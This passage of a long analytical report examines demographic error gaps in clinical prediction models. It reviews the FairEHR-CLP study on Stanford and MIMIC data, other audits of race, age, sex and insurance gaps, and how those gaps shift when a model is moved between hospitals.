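| STARR | +1.7 ± 0.9 | +1.0 ± 0.8 |
| MIMIC-III | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +0.2 ± 0.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | −0.3 ± 1.0 | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The gap for race is clearly larger than the gap for age only in EO on STARR and MIMIC-III, where the difference is nearly twice the standard deviation. In EDDI, the gap for race is modestly larger on STARR and negligibly larger on MIMIC-III. On MIMIC-IV, race and age are tied on both measures.

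Even these comparisons may be too generous, because the standard deviations measure variation between five runs. If every run used the same test patients, the standard deviations leave out chance variation in which patients were selected. That variation could be large in MIMIC-III, whose test set has only about 54 patients with delirium across all racial groups.

Gender's last place is more consistent, though its gap is only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points smaller than that of socioeconomic status, which is always the next smallest. If the order were random, the same attribute would come last on all three datasets only about 4% of the time. (EO and EDDI come from the same predictions, so the six columns amount to three separate checks.) Group size is also a reason to expect this result. Gender divides patients into two large groups, while race has several groups, some of them tiny, and chance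 alone produces bigger differences between small groups.

The age limit probably affects the comparison too. A cohort that starts at age 50 leaves out young adults, who differ most from the very old in how often they fall seriously ill. In a cohort of all adults, the gaps by age might well be larger, and might exceed the gaps by race.

The largest EO in the study, 5.9%, is an average over pairs of groups, so it understates a gap that affects only one group. With five racial groups, one could have had a true positive rate about 15 points lower and a false positive rate about 15 points higher than the other four.

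Neither measure shows which group is worse off, so a race gap does not necessarily mean more missed cases among Black patients. Röösli and colleagues found a lower AUROC for Black patients, but the direction can vary. One of the models that Al Noman and colleagues tested for ICU deaths on MIMIC-IV caught 80.5% of deaths among Black patients and 74.7% among White patients. Only 41 Black patients in their test set died, so the true difference could be zero or reversed. To learn which groups the errors affect, a reader would need the TPR and FPR of every subgroup, which the FairEHR-CLP preprint does not give.

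### Why the two measures rank the datasets differently

Averaged over the five attributes, EO is 3.2% on STARR, 4.4% on MIMIC-III and 3.5% on MIMIC-IV, while EDDI is 3.5%, 2.6% and 3.9% respectively. MIMIC-III has the largest average gap by EO and the smallest by EDDI.

For all five attributes, FairEHR-CLP has its highest EO and lowest EDDI on MIMIC-III. Wang and colleagues also ran five other models on the same cohorts, including two that feed text embeddings into a simple classifier with no fairness step. When each model's results are averaged over the three tasks, all six models show the same pattern. With embeddings from the language model RoBERTa, for example, EO is 5.0% on STARR, 5.8% on MIMIC-III and 4.5% on MIMIC-IV, while EDDI is 5.0%, 3.8% and 4.1%.

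The results for the individual tasks show where the reversal comes from. These are again averages over the five attributes, for the FairEHR-CLP model.

| Task | STARR: EO / EDDI (%) | MIMIC-III: EO / EDDI (%) | MIMIC-IV: EO / EDDI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 5.7 / 3.4 | 6.2 / 3.8 | 6.1 / 3.5 |
| Opioid use disorder | 3.5 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 3.0 |
| Readmission | 0.4 / 4.4 | 3.3 / 2.1 | 2.8 / 5.2 |
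| Average | 3.2 / 3.5 | 4.4 / 2.6 | 3.5 / 3.9 |

For delirium, the three datasets have almost the same gaps, and MIMIC-III is slightly worse than the others by both measures. Most of the disagreement comes from readmission.

Outcome frequency explains some of the difference between datasets. If a model misses an extra 10% of the readmissions in one group, that group's error rate rises by 10 points multiplied by the share of its patients who are readmitted. That is 0.8 points at MIMIC-III's readmission rate of 8% and 4.3 points at MIMIC-IV's 43%. EDDI depends on error rates, so the missed cases affect it about five times as much on MIMIC-IV. EO rises by 5 points in both datasets because it gives the true positive rate half the weight however rare the event is. This fits the readmission results, where MIMIC-III has a similar EO to MIMIC-IV but less than half the EDDI.

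That explanation doesn't fit delirium, where the outcome frequencies are even further apart (6% and 50%) but EO and EDDI each barely differ between the two datasets. Something else must be offsetting the effect, perhaps a different balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the published averages are too coarse to confirm this.

### An odd result for readmission at Stanford

The readmission figures for STARR deserve some suspicion. An EO of 0.4% means that the model caught almost exactly the same share of readmissions, and raised almost exactly the same share of false alarms, in every group on every attribute. An EDDI of 4.4% means that its error rates nevertheless differed noticeably between groups. Both can be true only if the groups differ a lot in how often they are readmitted. With the same TPR and FPR in every group, the difference between a group's error rate (eₖ) and the overall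 rate (e) is:

eₖ − e = (pₖ − p) × (1 − TPR − FPR)

where pₖ is the readmission rate in the group and p is the overall rate. Suppose the model caught half of all readmissions and raised false alarms for 5% of other patients. To produce an EDDI of 4.4%, the readmission rate of a typical group would have to lie about eight points above or below the average of 26%. That is conceivable for some age bands or racial groups, but seems too much for women and men. The preprint gives no readmission rates by subgroup, so outside readers can't check.

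The preprint's neighboring figure, for a comparison model without demographic inputs, can hardly be right. It is a STARR readmission EO of 0.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 over five runs. EO can't be negative, so even allowing for rounding, a standard deviation that large would require four runs with no gap between any groups and a fifth that accounted for the whole average.

STARR's low average depends on the readmission result. Without readmission, the average EO would be 4.6% on STARR, 5.0% on MIMIC-III and 3.8% on MIMIC-IV, so MIMIC-IV would have the smallest gaps by EO. The EDDI averages would be 3.1%, 2.9% and about 3.3%, which are too close to rank.

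The race gap on STARR also differs by task. The EO for race averages 5.2% over the three tasks, but for readmission it can be at most 2%, because the average over all five attributes is 0.4%. The EO for race on the other two tasks, delirium and opioid use disorder, must then average at least 6.8%, so a hospital predicting either one should expect a race gap larger than 5.2%.

### Gaps that remained after a correction

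All the figures for individual attributes show the gaps that remained after the model was trained to treat demographic groups alike. During this fairness training, FairEHR-CLP pairs each patient with a synthetic patient who has similar medical data but different demographics, and learns to represent the two in similar ways. An attribute could rank low because its gap was small to begin with or because the training reduced it. Wang and colleagues also tested versions without the fairness training, but report the gaps for those versions only as averages over all five attributes.

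This makes the attribute order less informative than it looks. A later study by Hooman and colleagues shows how much the order can change with training. They built FAME, a model designed to reduce error gaps on MIMIC-III, and reported its EO by attribute for the full model and two partial versions. Their "ethnicity" category combines race and ethnicity.

| Version of the model | Age: EO (%) | Ethnicity: EO (%) | Insurance: EO (%) |
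|---|---|---|---|
| Only the component that weights individual features | 3.4 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Only the component that weights types of data by their fairness | 1.3 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Full model | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Ethnicity has by far the largest gap in both partial versions of the model but the smallest in the full model, even though the patients, tasks and attributes are the same in each row. Hooman and colleagues conclude that age and insurance are more biased than ethnicity, which is true only of the full model. FairEHR-CLP's ranking of the attributes could depend just as much on the model. Its finding that race has the largest gap on two datasets would be stronger if an ordinary model with no correction produced the same ranking.

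This problem affects the comparison between datasets less, because the models with no fairness step show the same reversal between EO and EDDI.

### What could explain the differences

Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to "dataset-specific characteristics" but don't test which ones matter. The cohorts differ in hospital, period, type of ward, size, input variables and outcome frequency, and three datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

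Location can't explain the change between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, since both cohorts come from Boston. The race EO drops from 5.9% to 3.8% and no longer exceeds the age EO. But the race EDDI rises from 3.2% to 4.2%, so the race gap shrank by one measure and grew by the other.

Three fairly simple experiments, none of which needs new data, would help explain why the gaps differ. The team could train the Stanford model on a random 4,302 cases, the size of the MIMIC-III cohort, to see how much of the difference comes from sample size. It could also restrict all three models to the 18 or so variables they share, and sample the STARR and MIMIC-IV patients so that 6% had delirium, as in MIMIC-III. If one of these changes made the gaps more alike, that would point to a cause.

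### Later tests of the same method

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, although the code is public and Wang and colleagues offer sample inputs on request.

The closest thing to a replication is the study by Hooman and colleagues, who ran FairEHR-CLP as a comparison for their own model. They used 33,721 MIMIC-III patients aged over 15 from all ICUs and the first 24 hours of data. Their tasks were death in the ICU, a long stay and mechanical ventilation, and they compared groups by age, ethnicity and insurance. They found much larger gaps than the original study did on MIMIC-III:

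| FairEHR-CLP on MIMIC-III | EO (%) | EDDI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study: delirium | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Original study: opioid use disorder | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Original study: readmission | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Hooman and colleagues: death in the ICU | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| Hooman and colleagues: long stay | 12.8 | 3.9 |
| Hooman and colleagues: mechanical ventilation | 16.4 | 9.7 |

Leaving out gender, the attribute with the smallest gap, doesn't account for this, since it would raise the original MIMIC-III average only from 4.4% to 4.7%. The different EDDI formula probably doesn't either. For the same error rates, the version that Hooman and colleagues use never gives a higher value than the original formula with absolute values, though it could give a higher value than the signed version, which Wang and colleagues may have used.

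The tasks, patients and age range all differ, and any of these differences could widen the gaps. About 90% of the patients had mechanical ventilation by the study's definition, which includes oxygen therapy, so the false positive rate for that task is based on the small remainder. Researchers also tend to tune their own model more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The long-stay results look unreliable too, because FAME had an AUROC of 1.00, meaning it ranked every long-stay patient above every other patient after only 24 hours of data. A perfect score on such a task usually means that the answer has leaked into the inputs. These problems make it hard to say that Hooman and colleagues contradicted the original study, but their results suggest that gaps of 3% to 6% may not hold for other tasks and patients.

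Studies using other models don't all rank the attributes in the same order. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) measured how far each group's accuracy was from the accuracy for all patients. For the language model ClinicalBERT, the disparity was 37.8% for age, 12.1% for race and 1.9% for gender. Gender again had the smallest disparity, but the gap between age and race was much larger than on MIMIC-IV in the FairEHR-CLP study.

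*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a readmission model built on MIMIC-IV. The model's AUROC gap was 0.030 between insurance types and 0.011 between racial groups, and the paper attributes the insurance gap to differences in how complex the patients' conditions are. On the same dataset, FairEHR-CLP had a slightly larger gap for race than for insurance, but its gaps were measured in EO rather than AUROC, so the ranking of the two attributes could differ even if the models made identical predictions.

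## Whether other patient cohorts show the same order of attributes

In the FairEHR-CLP study, race or age had the largest error gap on every dataset and gender had the smallest. But its patients came from two hospital systems, and all were surgical or intensive care patients aged 50 or over. Other teams have audited models on far larger groups, including nearly all hospital discharges in two US states and most of the population of Scotland. Their results support the FairEHR-CLP findings on race and age better than those on gender. Age and race often show large gaps, though researchers have seldom compared the two directly. Sex made almost no difference in the Scottish audit, but in a 2025 study of US veterans it had a much larger gap than race.

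None of these teams compared all five attributes, and they used different measures. Three of the studies published the error rates needed to calculate EO, the measure FairEHR-CLP used. For two groups, EO is the average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap.

### Race compared with income and insurance

The largest audit, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024), covers 10.6 million adult discharges from hospitals in Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019. It uses state discharge databases that follow patients between hospitals, so it counts readmissions to other hospitals in the same state, which STARR would miss. Wang and Weiner's team is different from the one behind FairEHR-CLP.

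The team tested three tools that hospitals already use to predict unplanned readmission within 30 days. The LACE index and the HOSPITAL score are simple point systems, while the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) model uses age and more than 100 variables for medical conditions. The team ran the CMS model with its published coefficients and again after retraining it on half of the relevant discharges. It compared Black with White patients, and patients from the poorest quarter of zip codes with everyone else. The table gives the EO calculated from the published error rates.

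| Model | Maryland: race (%) | Maryland: income (%) | Florida: race (%) | Florida: income (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 7.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| HOSPITAL | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| CMS, published coefficients | 10.5 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| CMS, retrained | 4.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The race gap is larger than the income gap in seven of the eight comparisons and equal to it in the other, which agrees with FairEHR-CLP's ranking of race above socioeconomic status. The income measure may exaggerate the difference between the two gaps, though, because many people in a poor zip code are not poor themselves, which makes the two income groups more alike.

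The race gap ran in a less expected direction in Florida, where the retrained CMS model missed 41% of readmissions among White patients and 28% among Black patients. Its false alarm rate was higher for Black patients (38% against 30%), and so was its AUROC (0.72 against 0.68). All the models missed a larger share of readmissions among White and higher-income patients. By contrast, Röösli and colleagues had found that the AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care was lower for Black patients.

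The readmission models tend to predict higher risks for Black patients, so more of them cross the alarm threshold whether or not they are readmitted. Wang, Weiner and colleagues suggest that some of the false alarms reflect real need. The Black patients in these states had more chronic illness and longer stays, and some may have needed a hospital within 30 days without going to one. If so, a hospital that reduced false alarms among Black patients would take support away from people who need it. The discharge records can't confirm that need, because they contain only admissions that took place.

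The gap also varied by hospital. It narrowed as the share of Black patients rose, and it reversed for LACE and HOSPITAL in Florida hospitals where more than half the patients were Black. Small gaps did not indicate good care, since both Black and White patients had above-average readmission rates in Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black.

A much smaller study on MIMIC-IV found the opposite order. In *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm*, Kakadiaris (2024) used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict whether an ICU patient would stay four days or longer. The model had no access to race, insurance or gender. It identified 55% of long stays among Medicare patients and 69% among Medicaid patients, a gap of 14 percentage points. It identified 57% of long stays among both White and Black patients, although the paper's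 text describes a substantial difference.

Both results are uncertain. The subgroup tables include only 35 long stays by Medicaid patients and 60 by Black patients, and the 14-point gap is less than twice its standard error of about 8 points. The gap between Black and White patients also depended on how the study handled missing measurements. There was no gap when missing values were left blank, but the TPR for Black patients was 7 points lower than for White patients when the study filled in averages and 5 points higher when it filled in medians. The subgroup tables cover only 1,832 stays, a fifth of the 9,156 in the overall test, and the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

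The MIMIC-IV readmission model described earlier also had a larger gap by insurance than by race. Kakadiaris's model missed more long stays among Medicare patients than in any other insurance group, so its insurance gap may partly reflect age.

### Age, under its own name and others

The clearest comparison of age with other attributes comes from Scotland. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, audited SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, and family doctors use it to find patients who may need help before a crisis. The audit covered 4.3 million people, and the outcome was an emergency admission or death in the year after May 1, 2016.

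Scores differed most by age and hardly at all by sex. The team compared the share of each group that scored below each cutoff. The largest gap at any cutoff was roughly 40 percentage points between people over 65 and people under 25, about 30 between people in the most and least deprived fifths of areas, 20 between White and non-White people, and 2 between women and men.

These figures measure demographic parity, and an accurate score should flag more old people. The age comparison also includes only the youngest and oldest patients, which makes age look more important than it would if the team had split the whole population at a single age.

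Thoma and colleagues compared errors using two rates other than the TPR and FPR: the share of people below a cutoff who had an emergency admission or died, and the share of people above it who did neither. The first rate was higher for people over 65 than for people under 25. The second was higher for younger people and similar for women and men. AUROC was generally higher for people over 65 than for those under 25.

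The score was well calibrated in nearly every group, so these differences mostly reflect how risk varies within each group. The causes of admission matter too, because accidents and other external causes made up an unusually large share of the admissions the score missed, especially among men and people under 25. Past hospital records and prescriptions are of little use in predicting a car crash, so a better model would probably not close this part of the gap.

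The ethnicity comparison deserves much less weight. The dataset classes 22% of people as non-White, and 29% on the Scottish islands, although more than 90% of the country's population is recorded as White in the census. Another 11.5% have no recorded ethnicity, and they are about 20 years older on average than the rest.

Age can also cause gaps that seem to come from another attribute. In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) studied 41,327 adults admitted to three urban hospitals in 2017. The model they evaluated estimates the risk of death within six months and prompts staff to consider palliative care. Its TPR was 4.9 percentage points lower for Black patients than for non-Hispanic White patients (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.8), and its FPR was 6.0 points lower. That is an EO of about 5.5%,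 within the range FairEHR-CLP reported for race.

The model's accuracy was 5.1 points higher for Black patients because it raised fewer false alarms for them, but it was also more likely to miss their deaths. A hospital that compared only accuracy would conclude that the model worked better for Black patients.

Teeple and colleagues found a similar pattern among Hispanic patients, younger patients, patients with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and patients from poorer zip codes. Age is a plausible common cause, because it was the second most influential input, the model assigned lower risks to younger patients, and Black patients were on average about a third of a standard deviation younger than White patients. The gaps by race, ethnicity, insurance and income may therefore partly reflect differences in age. If so, a ranking of the attributes would depend on how strongly each one is associated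 with age, and that association differs between hospitals.

A 2026 study offers a more direct comparison of race and age. Pandey, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data*, used the records of 4.3 million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). From data for 2016, the models predicted which veterans would become homeless for the first time in 2017. Only 1.2% did so within 12 months. The team measured performance by AUPRC and took the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values:

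| Model | AUPRC, all veterans (%) | Gap between racial groups (points) | AUPRC, lowest racial group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| ModernBERT (a text-classification model) | 6.3 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (a large language model) | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

Llama had the smallest gap, but its AUPRC for the lowest-scoring racial group was half that of the random forest. Choosing a model by its gap alone would have given that group worse predictions.

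ModernBERT's racial gap in AUPRC was 9.2 points, which is large compared with its overall AUPRC of 6.3%. The racial group with the highest AUPRC scored about 13.4%, more than twice the average. Only a small group could be that far from the average, and in small groups a few cases can change AUPRC substantially. In the nine-month predictions, ModernBERT had similar AUPRCs for the two largest groups, 5.3% for Black veterans and 4.9% for White veterans, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the racial gap therefore comes from uncertain estimates for American Indian, Asian and Native Hawaiian veterans.

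The age gap is better supported. For the same nine-month predictions, ModernBERT's AUPRC was 8.9% at ages 18 to 29 and 1.8% at ages 80 and over, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The other two models showed the same trend. Part of the difference could reflect how often veterans of each age become homeless, because AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is.

Pandey and colleagues found only a small gap by ethnicity, 8.3% for non-Hispanic and 8.0% for Hispanic veterans. But the confidence interval is 4% to 20% for non-Hispanic veterans and only 6% to 9% for veterans of unknown ethnicity. Larger groups normally have narrower intervals, and non-Hispanic veterans should be by far the largest group, so the labels may be mixed up, or most veterans' ethnicity may be missing.

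### Sex can have the largest gap

Two recent studies cast doubt on whether gender generally ranks last. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained random forest models to predict readmission, pneumonia and death within 30 days of surgery, then compared Black with White patients and women with men. The table shows the gaps in the first test data, from 2013. A negative number means a lower rate for Black patients or for women.

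| Outcome | Race: TPR gap (points) | Race: FPR gap (points) | Race: EO (%) | Sex: TPR gap (points) | Sex: FPR gap (points) | Sex: EO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | +2.0 | +0.8 | 1.4 | −13.8 | −11.4 | 12.6 |
| Pneumonia | +3.4 | −1.2 | 2.3 | −17.9 | −9.3 | 13.6 |
| Death | +5.4 | −2.0 | 3.7 | +8.6 | −12.5 | 10.6 |

Measured by EO, the sex gap is three to nine times the race gap. None of the race gaps in true positive rate is statistically significant. The sex gaps in true positive rate are significant for readmission and pneumonia, although the pneumonia estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1 to 34 points.

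The model ranked women by risk about as well as it ranked men. The AUROC gaps between the sexes were between 0.02 and 0.05 and not significant for any of the three outcomes. The difference in errors arises at the alarm threshold. Davis and colleagues chose the single threshold that gave the best average of TPR and specificity (the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag). Women made up only 7.6% of the 2013 operations, so men's results largely determined the choice. Women also had all three outcomes less often. They tended to have lower predicted risks, and a smaller share of them crossed the threshold. The model missed a larger share of their readmissions but raised false alarms less often.

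The sex gap was probably smaller in FairEHR-CLP partly because the numbers of women and men were closer to equal. A veterans' hospital is an extreme case, but other patient groups also have many more patients of one sex, and a threshold chosen on the majority could cause the same problem in those groups.

Between 2014 and 2023, the differences between women and men in accuracy and specificity widened for all three original models. Recalibrating the models whenever overall performance slipped brought these gaps back to about their original size for readmission but did not narrow them for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy gap by race also widened, and recalibration did not close it. An audit from the year a model goes into use can therefore become outdated, as can its ranking of attributes.

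The sex gap can also change direction with the outcome. *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models* (Markus, 2025) used Dutch primary care records to predict readmission within 30 days (44,938 patients) and dementia within five years (30,985 patients). AUROC differed by no more than 0.02 between women and men. But the readmission model flagged women less often than men, so women had a lower TPR and FPR. The dementia model flagged women more often, so both rates were higher for women.

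Women were readmitted less often than men (9.8% against 12.2%), which could explain the readmission result. A lower outcome frequency can't explain the dementia result, because dementia was also slightly rarer among women (2.1% against 2.5%). Markus also trained separate models for each sex and found that this did not improve performance and widened the differences in error rates.

### Surgical models and studies that found no gap

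The most widely discussed surgical study, *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer* (Lucas, Schootman and colleagues, 2024), checked only race. It predicted readmission within 30 days for 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer, using data from a national surgical quality register for 2012 to 2020. It compared four methods: logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost.

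The team judged fairness by the 80% rule from US employment law. The rule compares how often two groups get a favorable prediction and treats a ratio outside roughly 0.80 to 1.25 as a warning. In a review of the field, *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Ahmed (2026) points out that the models passed this test for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for the "Other" race category, which included 5.6% of patients.

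The 80% rule is a form of demographic parity, so even a perfect model could fail it if patients in the "Other" group returned to the hospital less often. Ahmed notes that this group is also a mixture and may include patients whose race was recorded wrongly. Lucas and colleagues found significant differences between racial groups in AUROC, FPR and the share of readmissions missed for all four methods, so passing the rule did not mean that the models made equal errors. Black patients had a higher FPR than White patients in some models. The register also had no recorded race for 18% of patients, more than the Black and "Other" groups combined.

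Most surgical models have not been checked this way. Ahmed cites a review of 103 machine learning studies on surgery and anesthesia, in which 75% validated the model at a single center and only 13% tested it externally across several centers. A 2026 model for infections after abdominal surgery reached an AUROC of 0.93, but its developers did not compare its performance across racial groups.

Some studies found no meaningful gap. *Risk stratification with explainable machine learning for 30-day procedure-related mortality* (2022) describes models that predict death and unplanned readmission within 30 days for patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The models' AUROC did not differ significantly between White and non-White patients, women and men, or patients above and below 65. However, the paper prints the same p-values for sex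 and for age, 0.804 for death and 0.130 for readmission. One pair is almost certainly a copying error, so the result for one of those two attributes is unknown.

Several of the larger audits also include null results. The retrained CMS model had an AUROC of 0.74 in all four groups compared in Maryland. Teeple and colleagues found no consistent difference between groups in AUROC or calibration. Davis and colleagues found none in AUROC or two measures of calibration, and the Scottish score was well calibrated across groups.

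All of these null results come from measures that do not use an alarm threshold. In the same studies, the error rates at a threshold differed between groups, sometimes by more than 10 points.

### Which attributes researchers check

How often an attribute appears to be a problem also depends on how often researchers study it. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies, published up to December 2023, of bias in models built on health records. Eight focused on problems such as missing data or rare outcomes rather than on demographic groups. The review's summaries of the remaining 12 name race in five studies, socioeconomic status in four and gender in one. None names age as the basis of a comparison between groups.

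These counts are too low. For example, Röösli and colleagues compared patients by race and insurance, but the summary of their study mentions no attribute. Still, the pattern is striking because age had some of the largest gaps in the results from Scotland and the VA. Race may be known as the most biased attribute partly because researchers check it most often.

In the same review, nine of the 20 studies used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, which both come from one hospital, and five of those nine used no other dataset. Of the 12 studies that dealt with demographic groups, six used MIMIC. When several MIMIC studies agree on the order of attributes, they are partly repeating a result from the same patients.

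### Where the order holds and where it fails

The table covers the studies that compared at least two attributes.

| Study | Patients | Outcome and model | Measure | Largest gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Weiner and colleagues | 10.6 million discharges, Maryland and Florida | Readmission; two point scores and the CMS model | EO | Race | Income |
| Teeple and colleagues | 41,327 patients, three urban hospitals | Death within six months; hospital risk model | TPR and FPR | No clear order: similar pattern for race, ethnicity, age, insurance and socioeconomic status | No clear order |
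| Thoma and colleagues | 4.3 million people, Scotland | Emergency admission or death within a year; SPARRA | Share of people flagged | Age | Sex |
| Pandey and colleagues | 4.3 million veterans | First homelessness; random forest and language models | AUPRC | Age, or race if small groups count | Ethnicity |
| Kakadiaris | 1,832 ICU stays, Boston | Stay of four days or more; XGBoost | TPR | Insurance | Race |
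| Davis and colleagues | 1.74 million operations, VA hospitals | Readmission, pneumonia and death; random forest | EO | Sex | Race |
| *Risk stratification with explainable machine learning* | Patients with peripheral arterial disease | Death and readmission; machine learning models | AUROC | None significant | None significant |

The order partly holds in three of the seven studies. Race came ahead of income in Maryland and Florida, age came first and sex last in Scotland, and age or race came first among the veterans in the homelessness study. The order does not hold for the VA's surgical patients, where sex came well ahead of race, or for the small Boston study, where insurance came ahead of race.

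The claim that gender has the smallest gap is the weakest part of the order. The Scottish result supports it when the gap is measured by the share of people flagged, in a population with similar numbers of women and men. But among surgical patients at VA hospitals, more than 90% of them men, the EO for gender was above 10%. Both results could be right, because group size and the choice of threshold affect the gap.

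It is still unclear whether the gap is larger for race or age, since none of these larger studies published an EO for both. The Maryland and Florida databases would be well suited to comparing them because they record age, sex, race and insurance for nearly all of the 10.6 million discharges. Researchers could calculate EO for each attribute with the same models and patients.

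## What happens to the gaps when a model moves between hospitals

The evidence suggests that a hospital adopting a model from elsewhere can't assume the gaps measured there will also appear among its own patients. Gaps often change size when a model moves between hospitals, and some reverse. Part of the change is due to chance, because most groups include few patients who had the event the model predicts.

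### One death model in Boston and at Stanford

Röösli and colleagues tested the MIMIC-III benchmark model on Boston patients it had not seen, then ran it unchanged on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford. Finally, they trained a new model of the same design on Stanford patients and tested it on other Stanford patients. They selected patients by the same rules in both places.

| | Boston: share of patients | Boston: death rate | Stanford: share of patients | Stanford: death rate |
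|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 18,094 patients | 13.2% | 6,066 patients | 10.2% |
| Women | 44.7% | 13.5% | 41.0% | 11.6% |
| Men | 55.3% | 13.0% | 59.0% | 9.2% |
| White | 71.0% | 12.9% | 52.7% | 8.7% |
| Black | 8.2% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.1% | 8.1% | 15.6% | 11.4% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| Other race or ethnicity | 15.2% | 18.7% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Medicare | 57.1% | 15.3% | 51.8% | 10.5% |
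| Medicaid | 8.2% | 10.3% | 15.6% | 10.3% |
| Private insurance | 31.0% | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.1% |

The Stanford patients were more diverse and somewhat younger, with 37% aged 70 or over compared with 44% in Boston. White patients died more often than Black patients in Boston but slightly less often at Stanford. The death rate for Medicare patients was five percentage points higher than for privately insured patients in Boston, but only 1.4 points higher at Stanford. The Stanford records are also more recent, so the comparison is between time periods as well as hospitals.

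| | Boston model, Boston patients | Boston model, Stanford patients | Stanford model, Stanford patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| 95% confidence interval for AUROC | 0.842 to 0.879 | 0.810 to 0.843 | 0.839 to 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| TPR (recall) | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| PPV (precision) | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |

About 102 of every 1,000 Stanford stays ended in death. The Boston model flagged 29 patients per 1,000 stays, of whom 19 died, so it missed 83 deaths. The AUROC fell by 0.034 after the move and the two confidence intervals barely overlap, although Röösli and colleagues describe it as stable.

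The predicted risks were also too low. In Boston the model predicted an average risk of 10.4%, but 11.6% of patients died. At Stanford it predicted 7.0%, but 10.2% died. Since the alarm threshold stayed at 50%, lower predictions meant fewer alarms and more missed deaths.

Training on Stanford data raised the AUROC, meaning the model ranked patients better, but the share of deaths it caught did not rise. The new model still underestimated risk in every demographic group, and its estimates were worse than the Boston model's for the highest-risk patients, whose predicted risk needs to cross the threshold.

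### Race, insurance and gender at each stage

Predictions were worse for Black patients than for White patients at all three stages, by both AUROC and AUPRC. The gap was widest for the model trained at Stanford, which did much worse for Black patients than for any other racial or ethnic group.

The usual explanation, that a model learns little about a group that is rare in its training data, can't fully account for the gaps here. Hispanic and Asian patients were even rarer than Black patients in the Boston cohort, yet at Stanford the Boston model ranked them slightly more accurately than it ranked White patients.

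The insurance gap was less consistent. In Boston, predictions were clearly worse for Medicaid patients than for privately insured patients. When the same model ran at Stanford, its predictions did not differ meaningfully between insurance groups. The gap returned with the model trained at Stanford.

The Boston-trained model's AUROC and AUPRC did not differ notably by gender at either hospital. The Stanford-trained model tended to rank patients by risk more accurately among women than among men. But both models underestimated risk more for women than for men at Stanford.

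The team did not compare errors by age, so the study can't show whether age gaps persist when a model moves. At Stanford, the Boston model underestimated risk most severely for Medicare patients, who are mostly older. At the same predicted risk, these patients also scored about one point higher than others on the Charlson index, a weighted measure of chronic illness.

How much weight these patterns can bear depends on the number of deaths. The widths of the published confidence intervals imply test sets of about 3,250 stays in Boston and 1,000 for the model trained at Stanford. Combined with each group's share of stays and its death rate, this gives the approximate number of deaths behind each result:

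| | Boston model, Boston patients | Boston model, Stanford patients | Stanford model, Stanford patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among Black patients | 30 | 33 | 4 |
| Deaths among Medicaid patients | 24 | 104 | 15 |

The Boston model's result for Black patients at Stanford comes from only 354 stays, with 33 deaths. In a sample that size, a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 could easily score anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.89. With four deaths, the range widens to about 0.53 to 1, so the severe gap after retraining is almost no evidence that retraining made things worse for Black patients.

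The three stages are also not independent evidence of a consistent gap, because the last two used patients from the same Stanford cohort. The gap was in the same direction in both separate groups of patients, each with about 30 deaths among Black patients. A real gap is therefore plausible, but these results provide little information about its size.

The Medicaid gap appeared in the two tests with few deaths but not in the one with 104. The simplest explanation is that the gap was partly or wholly due to chance. There could also be a real gap among Boston's patients that Stanford's didn't share, but 24 deaths are too few to tell.

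### How each kind of change affects a gap

A model's inputs and formula stay the same when it moves, so any change in its gaps has to come from the data. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, distinguish three kinds of change, or shift:

- Demographic shift: the mix of patients by age, sex or another sensitive attribute changes.
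- Covariate shift: the inputs change for otherwise similar patients, for example because staff measure something differently.
- Label shift: the outcome changes for otherwise similar patients, for example because the hospital has a different policy or records the outcome differently.

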